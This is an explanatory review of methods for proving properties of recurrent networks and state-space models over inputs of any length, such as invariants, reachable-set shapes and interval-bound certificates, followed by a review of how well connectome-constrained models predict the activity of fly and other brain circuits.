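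The three levels of difficulty don't automatically carry over to transformers, because the proofs by Bournez and colleagues don't cover attention, which transformers use to combine information from different tokens. But a cap on the number of tokens has the same basic effect as a time limit. If the program always picks the most probable token, running the model up to the cap shows what it will write for one prompt. Running it on every prompt is also possible in principle, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens.

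## Proofs that hold for inputs of any length

No program can verify every recurrent network, but an engineer usually needs to verify only one. The difficulty depends largely on how long an input the guarantee must cover. Unrolling may be enough if the network reads at most 20 inputs, but a proof for inputs of any length has to work without following the run step by step.

### Unrolling

*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) describes unrolling as the only general approach before its own. Unrolling a network for t steps adds (t − 1)·n units, where n is the number of memory units (units whose values feed the next step). Each further step can multiply the time an exact verifier needs. A proof for 20 steps also doesn't cover step 21.

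Linear bounds take much less computation, but they get looser as the run gets longer, because the error from each unstable unit carries into the next step's sums, where new errors add to it. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, tried to tighten the bounds by splitting unstable units, as branch and bound does. Their program splits units at early steps first, because a tighter bound at step 1 also tightens the bounds at all later steps.

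They tested it on networks that read small photographs in pieces. For each of 50 photographs, they enlarged the allowed disturbance until linear bounds alone could no longer prove that the classification stayed the same. The program then tried to complete the proof by splitting a few influential units:

| Steps | Proofs recovered, 64 ReLU units | Proofs recovered, 64 tanh units |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
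| 12 | 26 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| 24 | 12 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| 32 | 12 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

The number of splits was limited, and in a longer run the same number removes a smaller share of the accumulated error.

### Invariants

An invariant is a set of states that a run can never leave. To prove that a network never reaches a forbidden state, it is enough to find a set I for which three statements hold:

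1. The starting state is in I.
2. From every state in I, every allowed input leads to a state in I.
3. I contains no forbidden state.

The first two statements imply that the run stays inside I at every step, however long the input is.

Take a single unit that starts at 0 and follows the rule

next h = 0.5h + u

where the input u can be any number between −1 and 1. We want to prove that h never exceeds 2.5. The interval from −2 to 2 works. It contains 0. The largest value one step can produce from it is 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, and the smallest is −2, so no step leads outside. And it contains nothing above 2.5. The interval from −1 to 1 would fail the second test, since h = 1 and u = 1 lead to 1.5. Unrolling the unit for ten steps gives a slightly better limit of 1.998, but only for those ten steps.

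The second statement is a verification question about a single pass, namely whether any state in I, with any allowed input, can lead outside I. An exact solver can answer it if I has flat sides and the units are ReLUs. Finding I is harder. The set of all states that aren't forbidden often fails, because it can include unreachable states that lead to forbidden ones. Suppose only the values from 3 to 4 are forbidden for the unit above. No run from 0 reaches them, but 5 is permitted, and with u = 0.7 it leads to 3.2. The proof needs a smaller set that leaves out such unreachable states, and Jacoby and colleagues note that finding one automatically is in general undecidable.

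For some networks an invariant is easy to find. If a network contracts and its inputs are bounded, any large enough ball of states is an invariant. Chaotic networks can have simple invariants too, such as the interval from 0.495 to 0.55 for the tent map with gain 1.1.

### Limits that grow with time

Jacoby and colleagues search for invariants of one particular form, in which each memory unit has limits that grow in proportion to time. Their example is a unit that starts at 0 and follows

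next v = ReLU(v + x)

with x between −3 and 3. If x is always 3, v grows without limit, so no bounded interval is an invariant. But we may only need to know that v stays below 16 for five steps. The program guesses that v is at most 3(t − 1) before step t. This holds at the start, when both sides are 0. If it holds before step t, then v is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t afterwards, which is the same limit for the next step. After five steps v is at most 15.

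To check this automatically, the program turns the memory values into ordinary inputs and adds the time t as another. The resulting feed-forward network is only one unit larger than the original, whatever the number of steps. The program finds the slope, here 3, by binary search. A slope is too small if a step can break the limit, and too large if the limit holds but doesn't prove the property. When a layer has several memory units, raising one unit's limit can invalidate another's, so the program uses mixed-integer programming to look for slopes whose limits all hold at once.

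The tests used six networks that recognise speakers from voice samples. Each had about 220 units, with memory in at most eight per layer. The tests checked whether changing each input number by up to 0.01 could make the runner-up label overtake the network's answer after 2 to 20 steps. The program proved that it couldn't in 1,919 of 2,850 cases, with a median time of about five seconds, and left the other 931 undecided. On a smaller network, the program took 2.5 seconds to answer a question covering 180 steps, while an unrolling tool had found no answer after 24 hours.

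The growing limits still only work for runs that have a final step, and they can be very loose. For the unit with next h = 0.5h + u, the smallest slope that works is 1, which gives a limit of 20 after 20 steps, although h never exceeds 2. Jacoby and colleagues had the same problem with their networks, and proved fewer properties over longer runs because the limits kept growing while the units' values usually didn't.

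### Following all the states at once

Another approach computes the set of states that the network can be in after each step. Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, describe these sets as stars. A star is the set of points reached by adding fixed directions to a centre, in amounts that satisfy a list of linear conditions. Multiplying a star by the weights or adding the set of possible inputs gives another star. Only the ReLU units complicate the calculation, because a unit that can be on or off splits the star in two.

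A network with n memory units and p outputs can produce up to 2^(Tn+p) stars after T steps. Tran and colleagues counted them for 25 inputs to a small speaker-recognition network. For some inputs, a single star was enough at all 20 steps. The worst input produced 3 stars at step 5, 34 at step 10, 377 at step 15 and 4,181 at step 20, where the calculation took more than six minutes. These are Fibonacci numbers, and if the pattern continued, there would be more than 10²⁰ stars at step 100.

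A faster version encloses each ReLU in a triangle, as linear bounds do, and keeps a single star. On the four larger networks of Jacoby and colleagues, it proved 1,672 of 1,900 properties, while the program that uses growing limits proved 1,241. However, it can be much slower than that program. For the network with four memory units in each of two layers, the star method proved 21 of 25 cases at step 20 and took about 500 seconds on average, while the other program proved 8 in under three seconds.

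Jacoby and colleagues had reported the small network as robust for all 25 inputs at every horizon, but Tran and colleagues found inputs that change its answer in 12 of the 25 cases at step 20. They also report that the older program still reported the network as robust when they made the allowed change a hundred times larger, which suggests a fault in the program or in how it sets up the question. Part of the disagreement may arise because Jacoby and colleagues compared the network's answer only with the runner-up, while Tran and colleagues counted any change of label. In the original tests, the exact unrolling tool had given the same answer as the older program on every question.

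*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses hybrid zonotopes to avoid the growing list of stars. Like stars, these sets add multiples of fixed directions to a centre, but some of the multiples can only be −1 or 1, so one formula can describe many separate pieces. Each unstable unit adds one of these two-valued multiples, so the description grows in proportion to the number of unstable units rather than exponentially. Checking whether the set touches a dangerous region can still take exponential time, because it involves solving a mixed-integer program, which may require trying many combinations of the −1 and 1 values.

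Zhang and Xu's example is a pair of carts connected by springs. One recurrent network, with four memory units, predicts how the carts move, and another, with eight, controls them. The exact sets contained 3, 5, 6 and 9 switches at steps 2 to 5. Zhang and Xu also ran the same formulas backwards from an unsafe region to calculate every starting state from which the carts enter it at step 5. Each step is a tenth of a second, so the example covers less than half a second of motion. The guarantee applies to the network that predicts the carts' motion, not to the carts themselves.

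If these sets stopped containing new states at some step, all the sets up to then would together form an invariant, and the proof would hold for all time. Both groups instead stop after a fixed number of steps.

### Replacing the network with an automaton

A finite automaton can serve as a substitute for a network that accepts or rejects strings of symbols. Because the automaton has finitely many states, a program can check its behaviour on strings of every length by examining each state and transition, a technique called model checking. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) learn such an automaton by running the network on chosen strings. The property they want to check guides the learning, so they don't first need an automaton that accurately imitates the whole network.

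The automaton may differ from the network, so proving a property of the automaton doesn't prove it of the network. A counterexample is more useful, because anyone can check it by running the network on it. It can also help find others. Suppose the network wrongly accepts "abc" and the automaton returns to the same state after reading "b". The automaton then also accepts "abbc", "abbbc" and so on, and if the network does too, the error probably concerns repeated b's in general. Khmelnitsky and colleagues call this pumping and use it to look for the underlying fault.

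### Boxes that grow while the network shrinks

The set of reachable states is usually too complicated to describe exactly, so it has to be enclosed in a simpler shape, and the choice of shape matters. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers agents whose actions depend on what they have seen before. Checking whether such an agent acts safely in a given situation requires knowing which memory states it could have when it gets there. Formal methods typically enclose these states in boxes, with a separate range for each unit. Calculating exactly how often the agent breaks a rule is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, so the paper uses probabilistic estimates instead.

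Boxes can fail badly even for a network that forgets. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give an example with two units:

next h₁ = 0.6(h₁ + h₂) + x/2

next h₂ = 0.6(−h₁ + h₂) + x/2

The input x lies between −ε and ε, and both units start at 0. Apart from the input, each step turns the point (h₁, h₂) by 45 degrees and multiplies its distance from zero by 0.6√2, or about 0.85. The network therefore contracts, and its true states always stay within about 4.7ε of zero.

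Interval bound propagation keeps only a range for each unit. If both ranges run from −r to r, the next ranges can reach 0.6(r + r) + ε/2 = 1.2r + ε/2. After t steps the half-width is 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1), which grows without limit. Together the two ranges form a square, which the network turns by 45 degrees and shrinks by a factor of 0.85 at each step. The upright square that encloses the turned one has to be √2 times as wide, so the net effect is growth by a factor of 1.2. Ramon Moore described this wrapping effect in the 1960s.

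A disk needs no new enclosure after a turn:

| Step | Half-width of the box | Radius of the disk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5ε | 0.7ε |
| 5 | 3.7ε | 2.6ε |
| 10 | 13ε | 3.8ε |
| 20 | 93ε | 4.5ε |
| 100 | 207,000,000ε | 4.7ε |

The disk of radius 4.7ε passes the second test for an invariant, but no box of any size does. A search for an invariant can therefore fail because it used the wrong shape, even when the network behaves correctly.

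### Three kinds of recurrence

Xie and Alanwar use this to sort recurrent networks by whether boxes can track their states. Many of their examples are state-space models, the best known of which is Mamba. These models read text with a fixed-size state and use the same amount of computation for every token.

In Mamba, each value in a layer's state follows its own rule:

next h = a·h + u

The numbers a and u depend on the layer's input but not on h, and a lies between 0 and 1. The rule updates each value of the state separately, so it can't rotate the state. Since a is never negative, the highest possible h leads to the highest possible next value. If the ranges of a and u are known, interval arithmetic therefore gives the exact range of h at every step. A simplified gated design called minGRU and the real-valued version of S4D, an earlier state-space model, have the same form.

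Repetition adds no further error, but the ranges of a and u can themselves be far too wide. In the ordinarily trained models, the bounds allowed the correct answer's lead to fall by hundreds to more than a hundred thousand times the amount implied by the models' actual sensitivity, but this factor hardly changed when the context grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens.

The second group, which includes the complex-valued version of S4D, has states that rotate, as in the two-unit example. Xie and Alanwar calculated bounds for two trained models of this kind, once with boxes and once with disks. With boxes, the typical overestimate was about 10⁶⁵ without added context, and with 1,024 or more tokens of context the numbers usually became too large for the computer to store. With disks, the typical overestimate stayed between 5,200 and 6,200, even for an unlimited context. For rotating layers with fixed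 weights, the disk's radius is at most π/2 times the smallest possible radius, however many steps pass.

In the third group, which includes the LSTM and GRU designs, gates that depend on the state control how much of it to keep. Boxes can then expand even though the network contracts. Xie and Alanwar constructed a contracting LSTM with two units for which the box always ends up at least 0.94 wide, however small the input uncertainty is. Their trained models behaved similarly. When Xie and Alanwar disturbed only one token, the largest disturbance that could be proved harmless using boxes fell by a factor of more than 8,000 within 16 steps, and beyond 128 steps no disturbance could be proved harmless this way.

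More detailed shapes stay useful over longer distances on gated networks. Zonotopes that keep 2,048 directions retained at least a tenth of the original tolerance at distances of up to 512 tokens in most LSTM tests. At 1,024 tokens, they did so for only 14 to 58.5 percent of documents, below the 80 percent that Xie and Alanwar had predicted. CROWN also retained a tenth at a distance of 64, but each bound took nearly three minutes to compute. It is an open question whether any description of fixed size works for gated networks over unlimited time.

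### Certificates for a repeated context

For the first group, Xie and Alanwar derive certificates that cover text of any length. The model classifies a document that follows a context made of one passage repeated any number of times. Each token may change within a given range, independently in every copy. A certificate is a proof that none of these changes alters the classification.

A single value of the state shows how it works. Suppose the passage is one token long, a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and u lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The middle of the range of h then settles at

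1/(1 − 0.5) = 2

and its half-width settles at

(0.1 × 2 + 0.1)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.75

In the first formula, 1 and 0.5 are the midpoints of u and a. In the second, the two values of 0.1 are the half-widths of u and a, and 0.6 is the largest a. This gives the interval from 1.25 to 2.75, and a value inside it stays inside after every step. For a longer passage, the program combines all the passage's steps into one before solving for the interval. The ranges from one layer then become the inputs to the next.

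This interval passes the second of the three tests but fails the first, because the state starts at 0. The certificate built from it covers only the limit of an infinitely long context. To cover every number of copies, Xie and Alanwar widen the interval to include every range the state passes through on its way from 0. In the example, the middle moves from 0 towards 2, so the wider interval runs from −0.75 to 2.75. This interval is a proper invariant, but more than twice as wide as the original.

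In practice, the widening makes certification fail far more often. For ordinarily trained models and disturbances of only 10⁻⁸ in each input number, the infinite-context certificate succeeded for 84 to 93.5 percent of documents, while the certificate for every number of copies succeeded for at most 0.5 percent.

A further version allows any text made from a given set of tokens. It was useful mainly when the set contained one token. For models trained to be provable, it covered 85.5 percent of documents with Mamba and 75.7 percent with minGRU when the set had one token, but none when the set had 8 or 64.

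### Training for unlimited text

Training a network to be provable usually means adding a penalty for wide bounds. For Mamba and minGRU, this has a blind spot if the training texts are short. In these designs, whatever enters a state value is multiplied by roughly 1 − a. Take the rule

next h = a·h + (1 − a)·v

with v uncertain by ±1. After n tokens, h is uncertain by ±(1 − aⁿ). With a = 0.99, this is almost ±1 after 512 tokens. With a = 0.9999 it is only ±0.05, but over an unlimited text it still grows to ±1. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by slowing the state down, without improving the bound for unlimited text.

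Xie and Alanwar tested this on film reviews of up to 512 words, where any word could be replaced by one of up to eight near-synonyms. Their first attempt largely failed. Mamba and minGRU models lost their certificates for an infinite context, mostly because some state values changed too slowly to detect on the training texts. The models' ordinary accuracy was also only 62 to 68 percent, and the researchers stopped the study.

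In the second attempt, the penalty used the bound that covers every number of copies, and training limited how slowly the state could change. The minGRU models classified 83.7 percent of reviews correctly. They had certificates covering every number of copies for 72.2 percent of reviews, only 2.8 points below the share certified without any context. They did about as well without the limit on how slowly the state could change. Mamba kept 99 percent of its certificates, but its accuracy fell below the researchers' minimum of 78 percent in two of three runs. A gentler training schedule alone preserved 78.5 percent of Mamba's certificates for an infinite context, so part of the first failure came from the original schedule rather than the blind spot.

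The speed limit also shortened the models' memory. After 4,096 further tokens of neutral text, those limited to about 512 tokens of memory retained no detectable trace of the review. This makes their certificates less impressive, since a distant context can hardly cause errors in a model that retains nothing of it. On a separate task that required memory, models were both certified and able to retain what they needed only when the limit was twice as long as the span they had to remember.

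### Proving a finished network or designing a provable one

A designer can choose any network that does the job and comes with a proof, and this freedom helped with the film reviews. None of the ordinarily trained models had any certificates against synonyms, even without added context. Judging by attacks, up to about half of their answers might be robust, but nobody could prove it. Training for provability produced certificates for most reviews, with a moderate loss of accuracy compared with the 85.8 to 90.8 percent that the ordinary models classified correctly.

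Someone who receives a finished network can't change its weights but can still choose the shape of the sets used in the proof. For the two rotating models, switching from boxes to disks was enough to get infinite-context certificates for 89 and 93.5 percent of documents, though only against disturbances of 10⁻⁸. Without a suitable shape, a proof may have to be very narrow. The proof for the language model's eight-step cycle, for example, covers only a tiny neighbourhood of the cycle.

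Designing for provability has been practical only on a small scale. The models of Xie and Alanwar have two layers of width 64, and none started from a pretrained language model. Their certificates also assume exact arithmetic. Retraining a large existing model to be provable might cost as much as building it did, and would produce a different network from the one people wanted to check.

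## When the wiring is known but the units are not: predicting brain circuits

An artificial network's file contains every weight and every unit's rule, but nobody has such a file for a brain. Neuroscientists can now map which neurons in a fruit fly's brain connect to which, and through how many synapses (the contact points where one neuron affects another). This map, called a connectome, lacks many of the numbers needed to apply the local rules.

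### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A simple model of neuron i is

τ_i × rate of change of x_i = −x_i + f(g_i·(s_i1·n_i1·x_1 + s_i2·n_i2·x_2 + …) + b_i)

The connectome gives the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i (n_ij), but not the strength of each synapse (s_ij) or neuron i's gain (g_i), bias (b_i) and time constant (τ_i), which sets how fast the neuron responds. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) points out that synapses that look alike can behave differently, because their effect also depends on which molecules they contain and how these are arranged.

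One missing number can make it impossible to predict a network's behaviour. For example, someone who knew the wiring of the tent-map network and the relative weights of its two units, but not the gain, could not tell whether its runs decay to 0 or become chaotic.

Some wirings reveal more than others about what a network computes. In *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, Talpir and Schneidman (2026) trained networks with each of the 4,096 possible wirings of four units to compute each of the 65,536 Boolean functions of four inputs. Training could change the weights but not add connections. Networks with certain wirings learned nearly all the functions, so knowing the wiring tells us almost nothing about what they compute. Networks with most other wirings learned only a few. Those with loops of two or three units tended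 to learn more.

### The same activity from different parameters

Circuits with the same wiring but different units can also produce the same output. Suppose unit 1 feeds unit 2, unit 2 feeds unit 3, and each multiplies a positive input by its gain. Unit 3 returns six times the value of unit 1 whether units 2 and 3 have gains of 2 and 3 or of 1 and 6. Recording only unit 3 can't distinguish the two cases, but recording unit 2 as well can.

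The pyloric network of crabs and lobsters produces a rhythm in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in turn. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) describes simulations of more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this network, each with a different combination of synapse strengths and cell properties. Very different combinations produced almost identical rhythms.

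This is less surprising once you count the unknowns. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) uses a simpler pyloric model with 15 parameters and compares its rhythm with five measured timings. Matching five timings generally leaves ten degrees of freedom. In a collection of circuits whose bursts all started and ended in the same order, seven of the parameters still covered more than 94 percent of their allowed range.

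Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulations can show how real circuits are built. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that measured values of many important parameters vary two- to sixfold in the real circuit. This partly addresses their doubt, because it supports the idea that animals differ in these parameters, but it does not show that they use the whole range found in the models.

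The hidden differences matter when conditions change. According to Marder, the crabs' rhythms withstood large changes in temperature and acidity, but extreme changes disrupted them in ways that revealed differences between the animals. A model that fits normal activity may therefore wrongly predict the effects of a drug or an injury. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* tested this with recurrent networks fitted to cortical recordings. Standard networks fitted the ordinary recordings best but poorly predicted what happened when experimenters used light to change the activity of particular cell types. Networks with realistic connections between cell types predicted these effects better.

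### How many neurons to record

If the wiring leaves several possibilities open, recording some of the neurons may rule out the wrong possibilities. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how many neurons must be recorded to do this. One network, the teacher, stands in for the brain. A second network, the student, has the teacher's wiring but not its gains and biases. Training adjusts the student's gains and biases until it reproduces the activity of a few recorded teacher neurons. They then tested whether the student also predicts the activity of the teacher's unrecorded neurons.

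Student networks given the teacher's wiring predicted the activity of unrecorded neurons well above chance, using recordings from only a small number of neurons. Students without that wiring failed to do so. The number of recordings needed depended on the dimension of the activity, not on the number of neurons in the network. Two of the teachers had wiring from real connectomes, one from the circuit that controls movement in fly larvae and one from the adult fly's head-direction system.

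A simplified case shows why dimension matters. Suppose the weight from unit j to unit i is u_i·v_j, and r_j is the output of unit j. Unit i then receives

u_i·(v_1·r_1 + v_2·r_2 + …) = u_i·z

The signal z is the same for every unit. We can't calculate it from the wiring, because the outputs depend on unknown gains and biases, but we can find it by recording one neuron. If a neuron with u = 3 receives an input of 0.6, then z is 0.6/3 = 0.2, and a neuron with u = 0.5 must be receiving 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. This works equally well for a hundred neurons or a million.

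If the weights are a sum of d such products, there are d shared signals and we need d recordings. The choice of neurons also matters, because recording a neuron with u = 0 gives no information about z, and recording two neurons that mix the signals in the same proportions gives no more information than recording one. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory likewise estimates which neurons are most useful to record.

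In the simplified case, many combinations of gains produce the same z, so a student can predict the activity without having the teacher's parameters. Such a student may respond differently from the teacher if someone silences a neuron. Real recordings are also less convenient than this example assumes, because they often show a neuron's output, which depends on its unknown gain.

The teachers in these tests were model networks, so the student's equations had the right form from the start. Those equations may not have the right form for a real brain.

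### A task in place of recordings

The fly's visual system seems to be a counterexample. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues predicted much of the system's activity without fitting their model to any recordings. They built a network of 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections from the connectome and trained it to estimate motion in film clips. They then compared the responses of its neurons with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

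ON cells respond more strongly to light getting brighter, and OFF cells to light getting darker. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models with the same wiring. The median prediction of the ten that did the task best was correct for all 32 cell types known to be ON or OFF. The models also correctly predicted that the cell types T4 and T5 respond to the direction of motion, and that the neurons that give them input don't.

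One reason is that this model had far fewer unknowns. Giving each of 45,669 neurons its own gain and bias would require more than 91,000 parameters. Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that neurons of the same type share their properties, and that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses, with one scale factor for each pair of connected types. That left 734 free parameters. These assumptions depend on accurate cell types. When the researchers merged the types into three groups (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed), the predictions were about as poor as with random parameters.

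The task narrowed the remaining possibilities by requiring the network's output to be right, which excludes many parameter values, much as recordings would. Models with the same wiring but random parameters still predicted ON and OFF preferences accurately, but not the direction of motion that cells prefer. The wiring and the signs of the connections were therefore enough to predict ON and OFF preferences, but the task was also needed to predict preferred direction.

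Sparse wiring probably helped as well. In a separate test, Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that classify handwritten digits, then tried to predict the units' activity from the wiring and the task. The median correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85 when 10 percent of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80 percent did. When they also supplied rough connection strengths, the median correlation was above 0.9 at every density.

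The 50 models did not agree on everything. For the cell type T4c they fell into three groups:

| Direction T4c prefers in the model | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Up (as in real flies) | 5.297 |
| Down | 5.316 |
| None | 5.357 |

The upward and downward models had opposite ON and OFF preferences for Mi4 and Mi9, two cell types that feed T4c. Measuring T4c's preferred direction is enough to choose the right group of models, which also has the right preferences for Mi4 and Mi9. This fits Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's result that a few well-chosen recordings can determine what the wiring alone does not.

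Choosing by task error alone is less reliable. The upward group's error was only 0.4 percent lower. *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling* reports that when researchers retrained such models under nominally identical conditions, the group with the lowest error did not reliably match the real neurons. Kording and colleagues also object that the parameters depend on the chosen task and may need refitting for another.

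The models can also perform the task by different means. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, silenced the outputs of T4 and T5 in all 50 models. Afterwards, 40 of them could handle at most two of eight test clips. The other ten handled more, so they must have relied partly on other cells. Dhawan also tested the models on a known illusion, in which flies turn when shown a stationary pattern that repeatedly fades from light to dark. For each of the pattern's two orientations, only three of the 50 models responded in the fly's direction, and none did for both.

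### When nearly correct weights are not enough

Some circuits need more precision than any connectome provides. A fly tracks its heading with a ring of neurons in which a bump of activity marks the current direction, even in the dark. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) trained networks with the wiring of four flies to remember a heading. After 40 steps, their errors were 0.3 to 1.6 degrees. Making all the weights 1 percent stronger or weaker raised the errors to 10 to 28 degrees.

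The network has to hold any heading, so a small shift of the bump must be multiplied by exactly 1 at each step. With a factor of 0.99, only 67 percent of the shift would remain after 40 steps, and with 1.01 it would grow by 49 percent. The heading would then drift towards or away from certain preferred directions.

When Yad and Nabila moved the trained parameters to another fly's wiring, the median error was 82 to 92 degrees, where guessing gives 90. They then trained networks with added noise, which made them sturdier but less precise, and refitted about 30 gains after each move:

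| What changed in the wiring | Median error before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of weak connections, same fly | 45° | 8° |
| Software that detects synapses, same fly | 83° | 61° |
| The fly | 88° | 57° |

Using different software hurt the models about as much as using a different fly, so even the measured part of a connectome is not exact enough for these models. Real flies lose their heading only gradually in the dark, and their synapses are unlikely to stay constant to within 1 percent. The trained models probably lack something that keeps the real circuit stable.

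More generally, even small errors in the weights can make forecasts of a chaotic network fail. In *Network reconstruction may not mean dynamics prediction*, Yu and Huang (2025) assumed that the unit rules were known and the weights were not. A student network learned the weights of a random 200-unit teacher network by predicting each next step of the teacher's activity. When the teacher settled or ran in a cycle, the student forecast it accurately. When the teacher was chaotic, the student's weights were still very close to the true ones, but its forecasts eventually failed, and the time of failure varied unpredictably between neurons.

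The tent map shows the same effect. Starting from 0.7 with a gain of 2, the values soon alternate between 0.4 and 0.8. With a gain of 1.999, the first few values are almost the same, but step 11 gives 0.217 instead of 0.4. An error of 0.05 percent in the gain ruined the forecast, even though the starting value was exact.

Yu and Huang analysed how errors in the weights affect forecasts of very large random networks. They gave two networks the same starting state and slightly different weights. The difference between their states died out below the transition to chaos and grew above it. The time until a forecast fails follows the same kind of formula as the horizon in a chaotic network, except that the initial error is the one the wrong weights cause in the first step. More training data improved the weights and kept forecasts accurate for longer, but these gains eventually levelled off.

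This failure concerns the exact course of the activity. Yu and Huang note that the general kind of behaviour is much easier to identify from approximate weights.

### Patterns that single neurons do not show

One such general feature is the dimension of the activity. In *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, Clark, Marschall and colleagues (2025) derive it for large random networks from statistics of the wiring. They write the table of weights as a sum of components, each equal to u_i·v_j times a strength. If a few components are much stronger than the rest, the table has a low effective rank.

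In their theory, how strongly and how fast a single neuron's activity varies depends on the overall size of the weights but not on the effective rank. The dimension of the whole network's activity depends on both. Two networks can therefore look identical in recordings of single neurons but differ greatly in the dimension of their overall activity. Similarly, two neurons that each fluctuate at random have one-dimensional activity if they fluctuate together and two-dimensional activity if they fluctuate independently, but each neuron alone looks the same in both cases.

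Clark and colleagues measured how unequal the components are in a connectome of 18,028 neurons from the fly's central brain. They squared the sum of the components' squared strengths, divided it by the sum of their fourth powers, and then divided by the number of neurons. If ten out of a hundred components were equally strong and the rest were zero, the result would be 0.1. A purely random table of connections gives 0.5, and the fly's gave 0.18. In the theory, wiring this concentrated leads to activity with fewer dimensions, and Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's result implies that such a network needs fewer recordings.

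However, a connectome supplies only one of the two numbers in this theory. The other, the overall size of the weights, depends on how strong a synapse is, which the connectome doesn't show.

Recordings of neural activity might supply some of the missing connection strengths. *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks* (Wakhloo and Mizera, 2026) shows that a direct connection between two neurons produces a faster peak in the correlation of their activity than an indirect route does. Wakhloo and Mizera used this difference to recover connections in a simulated network of 1,000 neurons from 5.6 hours of activity in 200 of them. The method gives the product of a connection's weight and the receiving neuron's gain, not each separately. It also requires activity that is steady on average and not dominated by a few collective patterns.

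### Whole-brain simulations

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated a whole fly brain with more than 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses, as *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes. Each model neuron adds up its inputs as a voltage, which leaks back towards a resting value, and fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. Only part of such a model is measured:

| Ingredient | Source |
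|---|---|
| Connections and numbers of synapses | measured from electron-microscope images |
| Whether a connection excites or inhibits | predicted by a classifier from such images |
| Resting voltage, threshold and time constants | taken from earlier fly models and recordings, the same for every neuron |
| Strength of one synapse (0.275 millivolts) | set so that a sugar signal activates the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis |

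The strength in the last row is the only parameter that Shiu and colleagues fitted, and their results held when they changed it by 30 percent. They used the simulated response to sugar to set it, so that response is not an independent prediction.

*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) extends the simulation to the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings, without retuning any of these values. The measured wiring also has uncertainties. Kenyon cells, which represent odours, average about 37 outgoing links in this connectome, compared with about 200 in an earlier one.

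*Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) uses the same neuron parameters as the earlier model for 139,248 neurons but drops every connection with fewer than five synapses. It also adds components found in neither the connectome nor the earlier model, two of which change how the simulated brain processes odours. Its learning results are therefore evidence about the wiring and these additions together.

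The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, but simulations of it are not necessarily more complete. The review *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a leading simulation that includes the worm's body and 136 of its neurons.

Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a simulation is right. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) connected a network based on the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained a second network to translate between them. The simulated fly walked, even though worms have no legs. If enough of a model is trained, its correct behaviour may depend little on the wiring.

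A common test is to compare the real wiring with a shuffled version. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, shows that the result can depend on how the unmeasured parameters are chosen. One of the models covers the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about odours, and Liu compared how accurately it remembered odours with real and shuffled connections from the Kenyon cells:

| How the unmeasured parameters were chosen | Accuracy with real wiring minus shuffled |
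|---|---|
| Tuned for the real wiring, then used for both | +0.09 |
| Tuned separately for each wiring | +0.09 |
| Tuned separately, within limits set by other measurements | −0.09 |

The decisive parameter was the share of active Kenyon cells that belonged to one subtype. Imaging suggests this share is about 44 percent, but at that value the model with the real wiring failed to learn at all. Flies do learn, so the model must be wrong, and comparing it with shuffled wiring could not have revealed the error.

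Two other results held regardless of how Liu chose the parameters. Separate dopamine pathways for reward and punishment improved learning, and the head-direction circuit needed its real pattern of connections to maintain a bump of activity.
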